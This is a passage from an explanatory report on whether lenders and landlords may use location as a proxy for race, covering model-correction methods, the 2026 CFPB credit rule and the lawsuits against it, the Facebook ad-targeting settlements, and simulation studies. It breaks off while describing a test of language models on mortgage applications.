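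The researchers rounded these results to the nearest 0.05, so the national neural network's 13 percent improvement could be anything from about 6 to 21 percent. Rounding could also hide some loss of accuracy, although they report that many of the fairer models matched the ordinary ones to the second decimal. They chose the best models using the same test data they used to report the results, which tends to make the chosen models look better than they are.

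The data had larger gaps. They included no rejected applications and no incomes, and the ratio of debt payments to income was missing for 59 percent of loans. About one in twelve of the federal mortgage records appeared more than once. Merrill and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with better data. Still, a gain of this size on several million loans makes it hard for a mortgage lender to assume that its existing model is the least discriminatory one available.

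The study offers no direct evidence about zip codes, because its models used only the state even though the dataset contained both. It does show how a model might use zip codes. When the researchers added the penalty to the national neural network, the estimated contribution of the wholesale lending channel rose from 0.9 percent to 6.4 percent, and that of the number of housing units rose from under 1 percent to 4.2 percent. These inputs may have helped the model identify groups whose scores it had to raise. A model with zip codes could do the same by raising scores in heavily Black areas, which would make location a proxy for race that favors Black applicants instead of hurting them.

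In the North and South example, the zip code is the only input, and 80 percent of one group but only 20 percent of the other live in North. The two groups' scores can therefore have the same distribution only if both places get the same score. A heavy enough penalty would give everyone 7 percent, as a ban would. With a lighter penalty, the scores could fall anywhere between 7 percent and the blind model's scores.

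### Equal approval rates and unequal accuracy

Caro and colleagues argue that regulators have paid too much attention to differences in approval rates and interest rates, and too little to whether a model predicts equally well for each group. They say credit scores predict default less reliably for minority applicants, a problem they call "differential validity." One reason is that credit reports contain less data on people whose families had little access to credit.

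Equal approval rates can conceal differences in how accurately a lender judges each group. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, 80 of each would repay, and the lender approves 80 of each. The lender has good information on group A, so 76 of the 80 it approves will repay. It has no useful information on group B and approves 80 at random, of whom about 64 will repay. The ratio of approval rates is 100 percent. But about 16 group B borrowers default, with lasting damage to their credit records, and about 16 applicants who would have repaid are denied. In group A, 4 borrowers default and 4 applicants who would have repaid are denied.

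The two aims can conflict. If a lender scores everyone in a group at the average, and the average is just good enough, it approves them all. With better data, it would see that some are bad risks and approve fewer. Caro and colleagues conclude from their simulation that regulators should weigh both kinds of disparity when they compare models. This seems right, and it weakens the mortgage test somewhat, because Merrill and colleagues report accuracy only for all borrowers together. It is also a reason for caution about removing location. When an applicant has a thin credit file, the address may be one of the lender's few clues, and removing it may make scores less accurate for those applicants.

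### Whether training on race is legal

A lender that trains its model on race seems to do what disparate treatment law forbids. Yang and Dobbie reply that the law prohibits treating people differently because of race, and that a corrected model prevents this. Two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, and the lender never needs to know an applicant's race. They add that courts have not applied the strictest review to some official uses of race, such as census questions about race and police descriptions of suspects that mention it.

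The law professors Prince and Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, think the process does in a real sense discriminate explicitly, though it does so to prevent the effects of discrimination. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) describes the problem more generally. Scholars largely agree that hiding race from a model will not stop discriminatory effects, but designers who take race into account may face claims of intentional discrimination.

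The legal risk probably depends on what the lender uses race for. Averaging race out is the easiest to defend, because the lender can say that it aims at identical treatment and accepts whatever approval rates result. Training a model to bring the groups' scores together is riskier, because a particular racial result is part of the objective. Setting a lower cutoff for one group is the riskiest. Yang and Dobbie favor this last option on statistical grounds but doubt that it is lawful after *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded a promotion exam because no Black firefighter would have been eligible for immediate promotion, and the Supreme Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters who sued.

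A lender that picks the fairer of two models before anyone has applied can argue that its case differs from New Haven's, because it takes nothing away from people who have already passed a test. But the Supreme Court has since become more hostile to race-conscious decisions, and in 2023 it ruled against race-based college admissions. Yang and Dobbie wrote before that ruling, and they mainly discuss the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments. A private lender must instead comply with the two federal credit and housing statutes.

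For credit other than mortgages, lenders may collect data on applicants' race only to test themselves. Kumar and colleagues explain that Regulation B defines such a test as an inquiry "designed and used specifically to determine" compliance with the law. Using the data to build a better scoring model may well fall outside that definition. Distribution matching can work with estimated probabilities of race, so a card issuer could in principle estimate them from surnames and addresses instead. It would then be using applicants' addresses to decide how much of the address's influence to remove, and errors in the estimates would carry into the corrected scores.

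## The case for prohibiting only deliberate use of location as a proxy

To correct a model for race, a lender has to collect or estimate data on race and then change its scores in response. Supporters of the narrowest rule would not require this. They would let lenders and landlords use location for any purpose except to favor or disfavor a racial group. In 2026 the main federal regulator of consumer credit adopted this position.

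### Location as information about risk

A mortgage lender has to consider disasters as well as local unemployment and house prices. Floods and wildfires destroy houses far more often in some places than in others, and lenders already have to check a property's location because federal law requires flood insurance on most mortgaged buildings in high-risk flood zones. Local risks can also coincide, because borrowers who lose their jobs together may miss payments just when their houses are hardest to sell.

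The cost of these differences remains even if a lender ignores them. Suppose everyone in the North and South example borrows $10,000, and the lender loses $5,000 on each default and charges borrowers enough to cover its expected losses.

| Applicants | Expected loss per loan | Charge if the lender uses zip codes | Charge if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | $200 | $240 | $350 |
| Group B, North | $400 | $240 | $350 |
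| Group A, South | $300 | $460 | $350 |
| Group B, South | $500 | $460 | $350 |

Without zip codes, borrowers in North pay $110 more than loans there cost on average, and borrowers in South pay $110 less. Charges also differ from each borrower's expected loss by an average of $130, compared with $64 when the lender uses zip codes. But safer borrowers pay for riskier ones under both systems, and A applicants in South pay the largest overcharge in the table, $160, when the lender uses zip codes.

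The American mortgage market has a subsidy of this kind between regions. In 2016 the economists Erik Hurst, Benjamin Keys, Amit Seru and Joseph Vavra studied loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the federally sponsored companies that guarantee a large share of mortgages. Interest rates on these loans did not vary with regional differences in predictable default risk, but rates on comparable private loans did. Lenders kept lending in the riskier regions, probably because the two companies bore most of the losses.

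Without such a guarantor, lenders may leave. At a uniform charge of $350, the lender loses an average of $110 per loan in South. A competitor exempt from the ban could undercut it in North and leave it with the South borrowers. Even if the ban covered every lender, each would gain by opening branches and advertising outside South. Something similar may have happened in California's home insurance market. State Farm stopped accepting new customers there in 2023, citing construction costs, exposure to catastrophes and the cost of reinsurance. At the time, the state did not let insurers use forward-looking wildfire models to set rates.

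This is a good argument against a complete ban on using location, especially for mortgages, but it doesn't establish that only intent should matter. Race would also improve the lender's predictions in the example, and the law forbids lenders to use it however accurate the result. Supporters of the narrow rule therefore need to explain why a lender may use race-linked differences that it picks up from an address. They usually answer that the lender treats everyone at that address alike and has no interest in anyone's race, which is an argument about the lender's conduct and has little to do with risk.

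### Whether liability for effects makes lenders consider race

Supporters of an intent standard also argue that disparate impact law encourages the racial thinking that discrimination law is supposed to prevent. A lender has to know or estimate each applicant's race to find out whether its use of zip codes harms group B disproportionately. If the gap is large, the lender has to decide whether to change its policy because of race. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed disparate impact from federal credit regulation, warns that lenders may try to balance outcomes by treating similar applicants differently. It cites Justice Antonin Scalia's view that disparate impact provisions in employment law place "a racial thumb on the scales."

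The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the rule, counters that the CFPB could not point to a single case of racial balancing in the five decades when credit regulation recognized disparate impact. The changes by lenders that it does cite, such as revising how they treat nontaxable income or applicants with criminal histories, apply to borrowers of every race. The complaint adds that credit is not zero-sum, since a lender can approve one creditworthy applicant without refusing another.

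The opponents have the stronger argument about ordinary policy changes. A lender that stops using zip codes and asks about savings instead may have looked at race to discover the problem, but it then applies the same rule to everyone. The CFPB's worry is more realistic for models whose training includes a penalty for racial gaps, as in the mortgage experiment with distribution matching. But disparate impact law required a lender to adopt an alternative only if it served the business need about as well, which is a much weaker requirement than equal results. A cautious lender might still have gone further than the law required, but the CFPB offers no evidence of how often that happened.

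### The 2026 credit rule

The CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. It published the final version on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. Lenders may still consider any information they obtain as long as they do not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The old regulation added that Congress had intended an effects test, the term in credit regulation for disparate impact. The new one states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test.

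Under the new standard for proxies, set out in an official comment on the rule, the Act prohibits neutral practices only if their criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. Using zip codes would therefore violate the Act only if they functioned as a proxy for race and someone chose or applied them in order to favor or disfavor people by race.

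Most of the CFPB's reasoning rests on the statute's wording. When the Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact under other laws, it has looked for words that refer to an action's consequences. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The credit statute forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and the bureau finds no reference to consequences there. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* calls this a faulty basis for the change.

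The main difficulty for the CFPB is another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other real estate transactions. That section also forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless unless appraisers could otherwise be liable for the effects of neutral factors. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, permit conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on an exemption for appraisers.

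The history of the credit statute favors the other side. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices." The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, relied on such reports when it adopted the effects test in 1977. The CFPB considers them too weak to override the text, and some of its supporters point out that Congress had written the basic prohibition two years earlier. Two federal appeals courts have found that the statute covers disparate impact, though with little analysis, and two others have assumed so without deciding. (The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.)

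Lenders also asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their own decisions, since other federal and state laws may still hold them liable for racial effects. The CFPB declined to answer in the regulation. It considered the guidance needed for its own statute too detailed for a regulation, and it has no authority over the other laws. The rule therefore neither forbids statistical testing nor assures lenders that it is safe.

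The CFPB also left it to the courts to decide what statistics can prove. Some in the industry wanted the rule to state that a racial imbalance alone is not enough to show disparate treatment, or that a lender does not discriminate merely by receiving fewer minority applications than its peers. Because the rule includes neither statement, a plaintiff can still offer a racial gap as evidence of intent, though a judge may require more.

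Federal examiners are unlikely to look for such patterns themselves. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect. The bureau told Congress that it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An example would be an email in which a manager explains why the lender avoids an area, but lenders seldom write such emails and models do not produce them.

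### An executive's zip code and a model's zip code

The new standard is easiest to apply when a person picked the zip code. Suppose an executive tells staff to refuse applications from South because most people there belong to group B. The zip code works as a proxy and the executive chose it for that purpose, so the lender has broken the law, even though South applicants do default more often. The executive may cite the default rate to hide the real reason.

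Now suppose that the executive refuses South applicants because 9.2 percent of them default, and knows the area's racial makeup. The lender would probably win. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A court that read the credit rule the same way would not treat knowledge of the racial effect as intent. The applicant would need other evidence, such as loans the lender still makes in a poor white area with the same default rate.

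A learned model is further from meeting the standard. The lender's engineers train it on past loans to predict default, and the training procedure gives South a heavy weight. Part of that weight reflects race, as in the worked example, but nobody chose the zip code to stand in for race, and the training procedure has no intentions. The model approves everyone in North and nobody in South, as the prejudiced executive would, but its decisions are lawful under the credit rule.

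If the lender tests its model, learns that the zip code mostly stands in for race, and keeps using it, a plaintiff could cite the words "or applied" to argue that the lender now applies the proxy intentionally. This argument would usually fail under the reasoning in *Feeney*, since the lender may be keeping the model because it predicts default. The claim would be stronger if the lender had found another model that predicted equally well with a smaller racial gap and rejected it without a business reason. A jury might infer a racial motive from that rejection, although the rejection does not prove one.

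This gives lenders a reason not to test, because a lender that never checks its model's racial effects creates no record of having known about them. Testing and then correcting the model may also be risky, because the standard covers criteria meant to favor a racial group as well as those meant to disadvantage one. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites comments by the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders fear the CFPB would treat such corrections as disparate treatment. Two of its fellow plaintiffs, the consulting firms BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination and claim they have already lost work because of the rule. They have a financial interest in the case, but one would expect them to lose business if lenders were testing less.

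Some commenters argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models, because intent is hard to prove with them. The CFPB answered that disparate treatment law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that liability for effects could burden developers whose models might expand access to credit. Neither point helps an applicant whom a model rejects because of an unintended proxy. The bureau accepts this result and describes it as Congress's choice.

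### Branches, advertising and redlining

A lender can also avoid a neighborhood without rejecting anyone, by making sure few residents apply. Regulation B has long barred lenders from discouraging applications on a prohibited basis, and regulators used this provision against redlining. They looked for service areas that excluded minority neighborhoods, a lack of branches and advertising in those neighborhoods, and far fewer applications from them than similar lenders received.

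The 2026 rule limits discouragement to spoken or written words and visual images. A lender's decisions about where to open branches, advertise or hold events no longer count as discouragement, whatever message residents take from them. Words or images count only if the lender knows, or should know, that they would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected attribute. The CFPB adds examples of acceptable statements, such as advice to check a neighborhood's schools, grocery stores and crime statistics before buying a home.

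Industry groups welcomed the change, arguing that choosing a branch location is a routine business decision and that advertising to one audience does not insult another. Many of these choices are innocent. A small credit union has to open its branch somewhere, and a regulator that treats every area without a branch as a message to the people who live there will make mistakes.

But the new definition leaves out even some deliberate discrimination. Suppose a card issuer advertises in North but not in South, expressly to avoid group B. The issuer has made no discouraging statement. The statute protects an "applicant," and people in South who never hear of the card do not apply. The CFPB recognizes this gap elsewhere in the rule. It explains that without a ban on discouragement, a lender could post a sign excluding people over 65, arguably without violating the Act toward those who then stay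 away. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that avoiding an area in this way would no longer violate the rule, even if the lender intended to discriminate.

According to the complaint, the CFPB replied that discrimination before an application "remains addressable." That seems doubtful if the discrimination consists only of where the lender advertises. The Fair Housing Act may cover such discrimination for mortgages, but for other credit, residents would have to rely on older civil rights statutes or state law.

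### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in a federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the phrase "on the basis of" does refer to consequences. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit statute five years later. The Alliance also notes that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies to such arguments that a later Congress's failure to change a law is little evidence of what the law means.

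The other objections concern how the bureau reached its decision. The plaintiffs argue that it identified no concrete problem with the old regulation, relied on speculation about what liability "may" deter, and ignored evidence of continuing discrimination. In a 2024 study by the CFPB and the Justice Department, for instance, Black and white testers posed as well-qualified small-business owners and made 100 visits to bank branches. The Black testers received less encouragement to apply, and staff more often steered them toward products they had not requested. The plaintiffs also object that the public had only 32 days to comment, over Thanksgiving, and that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to run the bureau. The CFPB says the number of comments proves that people had enough time.

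The lack of evidence probably matters less for disparate impact than for the rest of the rule. If the statute does not provide for an effects test, the CFPB cannot keep one, even if it is useful. The bureau's changes to the discouragement rules rest more on its own judgment about what is necessary, so a court has more reason to ask what that judgment was based on.

Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. Under Judge Beryl Howell's schedule, the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB about disparate impact.

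The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) describes it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs challenge the same three parts of the rule, on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs, which lend to disadvantaged groups. They stress that the old discouragement provision stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. The case is at an early stage.

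### What remains of disparate impact

Financial Services Perspectives (2026), another legal blog, points out that the credit rule does not affect disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law. Mortgage applicants and rejected tenants can therefore still challenge unintended racial effects. Applicants for credit cards, car loans or business loans can no longer rely on federal regulation for such a claim, though they could still try to persuade a court to read the statute differently from the CFPB.

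This is backward, because a mortgage lender has a better business reason than a card issuer to consider location. Yet the mortgage lender must still justify the racial effects of using it, while the federal rule no longer requires a card issuer to do so.

HUD's proposal to delete its own disparate impact regulation would not end claims under the Fair Housing Act, but without the regulation, lower courts would have to work out details such as who must prove what. A tenant challenging a landlord's use of zip codes could still win, but the outcome would be harder to predict.

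Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims. An April 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined them. Enforcement now depends mostly on private plaintiffs and the states.

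Some states, including Illinois, have become more active. In a 2025 settlement, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state had alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college and so penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. Using a college's default rate is much like using a zip code, because the lender judges an applicant by what other people from the same place did.

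Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported in September that the industry group had asked a federal court to strike down the rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits. If courts accepted that argument in general terms, their decision would threaten other states' laws and be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact.

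### Programs meant to help

The credit standard applies to a lender that wants to help a racial group as well as to one that wants to exclude it. Congress made an exception in 1976 for special purpose credit programs. Under the old regulation, a bank had to set out such a program in a written plan and could limit it to people who shared a protected attribute, including race, if they would otherwise probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms.

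The 2026 rule forbids for-profit lenders to use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They may still use religion, age, marital status or receipt of public assistance, but under requirements so strict that the National Fair Housing Alliance considers any program practically impossible. According to the complaint, a lender would have to declare that it would refuse credit outside the program to every member of the group. The rule does not change programs run by nonprofits or those that other laws expressly authorize. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau is also withdrawing a 2020 advisory that explained how to set up such programs.

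The CFPB argues that Congress intended these programs for people who would "effectively be denied credit" without them, and the bureau says it knows of no market today where race or sex has that result. The plaintiffs reply that Congress was responding to evidence of discrimination, which can include higher prices as well as refusals, and that no group was completely shut out of credit even in 1976. They also point out, in what seems to be one of their better arguments, that the bureau takes its standard from the legislative history, which it had treated as insufficient on disparate impact.

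Banks have often used location, rather than the borrower's race, to decide who qualifies for help. In 2022 Bank of America announced mortgages with no down payment or closing costs for first-time buyers in selected areas, including Black and Hispanic neighborhoods in five cities. Eligibility depended on the buyer's income and the home's location, so a white buyer could qualify. Other banks have offered grants for buying homes in census tracts where most residents are Black or Hispanic.

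A grant of this kind probably fits the CFPB's definition of an unlawful proxy. The tract is a neutral criterion, but the bank chose it because of its residents' race, intending to benefit them. A July 2025 Justice Department memo to recipients of federal funds similarly gives geographic targeting as an example of a neutral criterion that can be an unlawful proxy. The memo is guidance and does not make every place-based program illegal. An organization that chooses an area for its poverty or its lack of banks faces much less legal risk than one that chooses it for its racial composition.

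Supporters of the intent standard can fairly call it consistent, since a lender that may not exclude South to avoid group B also may not favor South to reach group B. In practice, though, the standard is likely to catch more lenders that are trying to help a group than lenders that are harming one. A bank that wants to close a racial gap announces its purpose and, under the old regulation, had to put it in writing. Intent is harder to establish when a lender avoids a group, because the lender either doesn't disclose its purpose or, if its model avoids the group by accident, has none.

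Lenders can offer outreach more easily than better terms. Under the new rule, encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others, so a lender could advertise heavily in South, but the same provision protects a lender that advertises only in North. Commenters warned of signs reading "Whites encouraged to apply." A comment to the old regulation had allowed lenders to seek out traditionally disadvantaged groups, and the CFPB deleted it as unnecessary.

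The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 avoids the proxy problem because it does not refer to the racial composition of neighborhoods. It requires federal regulators to assess whether banks meet the credit needs of their whole communities, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. A census tract generally counts as low- or moderate-income if its median family income is below 80 percent of the median for the surrounding area. A bank that lends more in these tracts to satisfy examiners is responding to income and location. A strict ban on considering location would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

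The Act is a limited remedy for racial gaps. It covers banks but not independent mortgage companies, and one industry commenter complained that the CFPB had used disparate impact to impose a similar duty on those companies indirectly. It also measures lending by place, and that lending may not reach the people whom redlining excluded. If South were a low-income tract, a bank could get credit under the Act for lending there even if every borrower belonged to group A.

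## Whether removing location narrows racial gaps

People who would ban the use of location and people who would correct for it disagree mainly about what happens after a lender deletes the zip code. In the North and South example, the zip code was the only thing the lender knew, so deleting it gave everyone a score of 7 percent and eliminated the racial gap. But real applications contain dozens of other facts, some of which depend on where the applicant lives.

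### A store card that reveals the zip code

Suppose that a department store near South issues its own card. Of the applicants in the example, 90 percent in South and 10 percent in North hold it. Within each zip code, cardholders are no different from anyone else in race or default risk. The lender deletes the zip code and retrains its model with the card as an input. Of the 1,000 cardholders, 900 live in South, so the model predicts that they will default at this rate:

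(0.9 × 9.2) + (0.1 × 4.8) = 8.76 percent

For non-cardholders, the shares are reversed and the prediction is 5.24 percent. With a cut-off of 7.5 percent, the lender refuses cardholders and approves everyone else.

| | Zip code used | Zip code deleted, card used | Neither used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 80% | 74% | 100% |
| Group B approved | 20% | 26% | 100% |
| Gap in percentage points | 60 | 48 | 0 |
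| Expected defaults | 48 in 1,000 loans | 52 in 1,000 loans | 140 in 2,000 loans |

Deleting the zip code closes only a fifth of the gap. It changes the decision for 200 people, because 100 cardholders in North are now refused and 100 South applicants without the card are now approved. An examiner who swapped North and South addresses would find nothing wrong, and a statutory ban on using location might not cover a store card. The correction formula would reduce the penalty for holding the card from 3.5 points to 1.3, but the lender would still refuse cardholders at this cut-off.

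The racial gap in approval rates is smaller when the card is a weaker predictor of location. If 60 percent of South applicants and 40 percent of North applicants held the card, the prediction for cardholders would be 7.44 percent, and the lender would approve everyone. If those shares were 70 and 30 percent, the gap would be 24 points.

Several weak clues can together predict where an applicant lives. Suppose the model has eleven of them, each true of 70 percent of applicants in South and 30 percent in North, and unrelated to one another within each place. The model would in effect count them and refuse anyone with six or more. The gap would be about 51 points, larger than with the store card, even though no single clue predicts an applicant's address well. A regulator who looked for proxies one at a time could easily miss all eleven.

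### Facebook's audience tool without zip codes

The closest real-world test of removing location comes from advertising. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and found other users who resembled them. A bank whose customers were mostly white could therefore end up advertising mostly to white people. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, and the parties settled a year later.

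Under the settlement, the tool could no longer consider a user's zip code for housing, credit or job ads. It also had to ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, and whom users said they were interested in. It could still consider country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the new version Special Ad Audiences.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two versions by giving both the same lists of voters, taken from public records in New York and North Carolina. They found that deleting gender made little difference to the gender of the audience. When the list contained only women, the old version delivered a generic ad to an audience that was 96.1 percent women, and the new version to one that was 91.2 percent women. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99 percent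 men with the old version and over 95 percent men with the new one.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The researchers made one list of 900,000 Black voters and another of 900,000 white voters in North Carolina, where voter records include race. They used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach to work out what share of each list was in a given audience.

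| Voters on the uploaded list | Version of the tool | Share of Black voters in the audience | Share of white voters in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this trial, the racial skew did not shrink. Starting from a list of Black voters, the new version included Black voters at five times the rate of white voters, compared with just under four times for the old version. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the new version was slightly less skewed than the old one, but most of the skew remained.

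These figures cover only voters whose race the researchers knew, and most people in the audiences were not in the records. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the racial results suggestive. Facebook also removed eight fields at once, so the test doesn't show what deleting the zip code did by itself. Still, removing the other seven fields too should have made it harder for the tool to reproduce a racial skew.

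In another experiment, the researchers uploaded a list of Facebook employees, whom they found by generating possible company email addresses, and asked the new version of the tool to find similar people. Of the ads it delivered, 47 percent went to users in California, compared with 2 percent for an audience based on random Americans. The tool may have used region, which the settlement allowed. A rule against using zip codes does little to reduce differences between regions if the company can still use larger areas.

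Changing the tool also did not change how Facebook delivers ads. After an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook's delivery algorithm determines which members see the ad, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. The researchers ran different job ads to the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. Women were 72 percent of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs, while men were 66 percent of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

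### The 2022 settlement with Meta

The federal government's case against Meta, formerly Facebook, concerned ad delivery as well as targeting. According to Sandy and colleagues, the government alleged that the company's algorithms had a disparate impact by disproportionately steering housing ads away from users in protected groups. HUD brought a charge in 2019, and the Justice Department announced a settlement in June 2022.

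In the 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system that would bring the people who see a housing ad closer, in sex and estimated race, to the audience the advertiser selected. The 2019 settlement had barred the company from using certain information, while this one required a particular kind of result, much as Gillis recommends for lending.

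Meta introduced the system in January 2023 and agreed on numerical targets with the government, with court supervision due to last until June 2026. The company estimates users' race with a form of BISG, which combines surnames with locations. Meta had stopped using zip codes to choose audiences, but it now needed users' locations to measure whether its ads reached different races. A complete ban on using location would have made that measurement harder.

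The targets cover only who sees an ad, not who gets an apartment or a loan. Meta can meet them without anyone learning whether the earlier removal of zip codes helped.

### A simulated lender without race or its closest proxies

The evidence on lending itself comes mostly from simulations. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used Boston-area mortgage application records to simulate a lender. Gillis trained a machine learning model on 2,000 applicants, with more than 40 variables for each, and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others. One version excluded race, and another excluded race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it.

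Removing the ten variables narrowed the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants but did not close it. Part of the narrowing had little to do with race. A model with fewer variables has less information to distinguish borrowers, so its predictions move closer to the average, which brings the two medians closer together. Gillis attributes the remaining gap to the way variables correlate and interact, which a ranking of individual correlations does not capture. The eleven weak clues in the example have the same effect.

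In these data, Gillis found that the mortgage variables identified Black borrowers better than the Boston region's zip code tabulation areas did, apparently scoring 0.86 against 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. (One sentence in the article reverses these figures, which contradicts its description of the graph.) This ranking may not hold everywhere, since location alone, measured in smaller areas, scored 0.90 in the CFPB's national test.

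The records did not include defaults, so Gillis simulated them with a model of which applications lenders had rejected, scaled to match published default statistics. This is a weakness in a study of discrimination, because if those lenders had treated minority applicants unfairly, some of that unfairness would appear in the simulation as higher default risk. The experiment is good evidence that a model can recreate a gap without the obvious proxies, but we can learn little from it about how large the gap would be for a real lender.

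Removing an input can even widen a gap if the model needs that input to interpret others. In an example from Gillis, colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having a degree is weaker evidence about a minority borrower's ability. A model that includes race can learn to give a missing degree less weight for minority borrowers, while a model without race applies the same weight to everyone. Zip codes could sometimes help in the same way. If South has few bank branches, many reliable people there may have thin credit files, and a model with zip codes could learn not to penalize them for it.

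In *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, Gillis (2024) doubts that the rival method's correction formula works reliably, for a related reason: models can differ in how much they attribute to race, so they can produce different gaps once a lender averages race out.

### Flexible models and inferred race

Deleting proxies can also fail because the gap may not depend on inferring race or place. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Predictably Unequal?*, using 9.4 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. Their standard models did not include race, zip code or census tract, and used only the state as geographic information.

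They compared a traditional statistical model with a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees and can combine inputs in far more ways. A more powerful model like this can hurt a minority group in two ways.

A more flexible model can raise a group's average predicted risk even if race has no connection with default once the credit score is known. Suppose that default risk changes little over most of the range of credit scores but rises steeply at the bottom. A simple model will underestimate the risk of people with very low scores, and a flexible one will correct this. If group B has more people with very low scores, its average predicted risk will go up.

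The researchers call the other mechanism triangulation. A flexible model may use a combination of income, credit score and loan size that is common in one group as a substitute for race. The store card is a single input that substitutes for location in the same way.

To separate the effect of flexibility from that of inferring race, the researchers gave race to the simple model and measured how much its accuracy improved. If the random forest predicted better mainly because it inferred race, adding race should have given the simple model most of the same advantage. Instead, flexibility accounted for 69 to 98 percent of the random forest's improvement over the simple model, depending on the measure of accuracy and the order of the steps. The random forest was somewhat better at identifying Black and Hispanic borrowers, but the difference was small on the scale that Gillis used (0.753, compared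 with 0.749 for the simple model).

Fuster and colleagues then simulated a competitive market in which lenders used each model to decide whom to accept and what to charge.

| | Simple model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| White non-Hispanic applicants accepted | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Gap in acceptance | 12.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Gap in average interest rate | 0.11 points | 0.15 points |

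The better model slightly reduced the racial gap in acceptance rates but increased the gap in what borrowers paid. A regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would think the model had reduced racial disparities.

These results are a problem for supporters of a location ban. The simulated lenders had no location data more specific than the state, yet they rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as white ones. The mortgage models that Merrill and colleagues tested also produced large gaps without using zip codes. Credit scores, debts and down payments can be enough to produce a racial gap.

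The study does not show how much a ban would narrow the racial gap, because it has no version with zip codes for comparison. If adding zip codes would have made the gap much wider, leaving them out was worthwhile. The researchers also divided up the improvement in accuracy, not the racial gap. The data include only loans that lenders had made, so the behavior of rejected applicants is unknown.

### Language models and neighborhood data

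Lenders have begun to use language models in underwriting, and these models can react to neighborhood information even without training on default records. In November 2026, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested four small open models in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. Lenders had denied all of the applications, and each came from a census tract with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population.

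The researchers gave each model two versions of the application. One had the tract's true minority share and relative income. The other had the figures for a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were identical in both.

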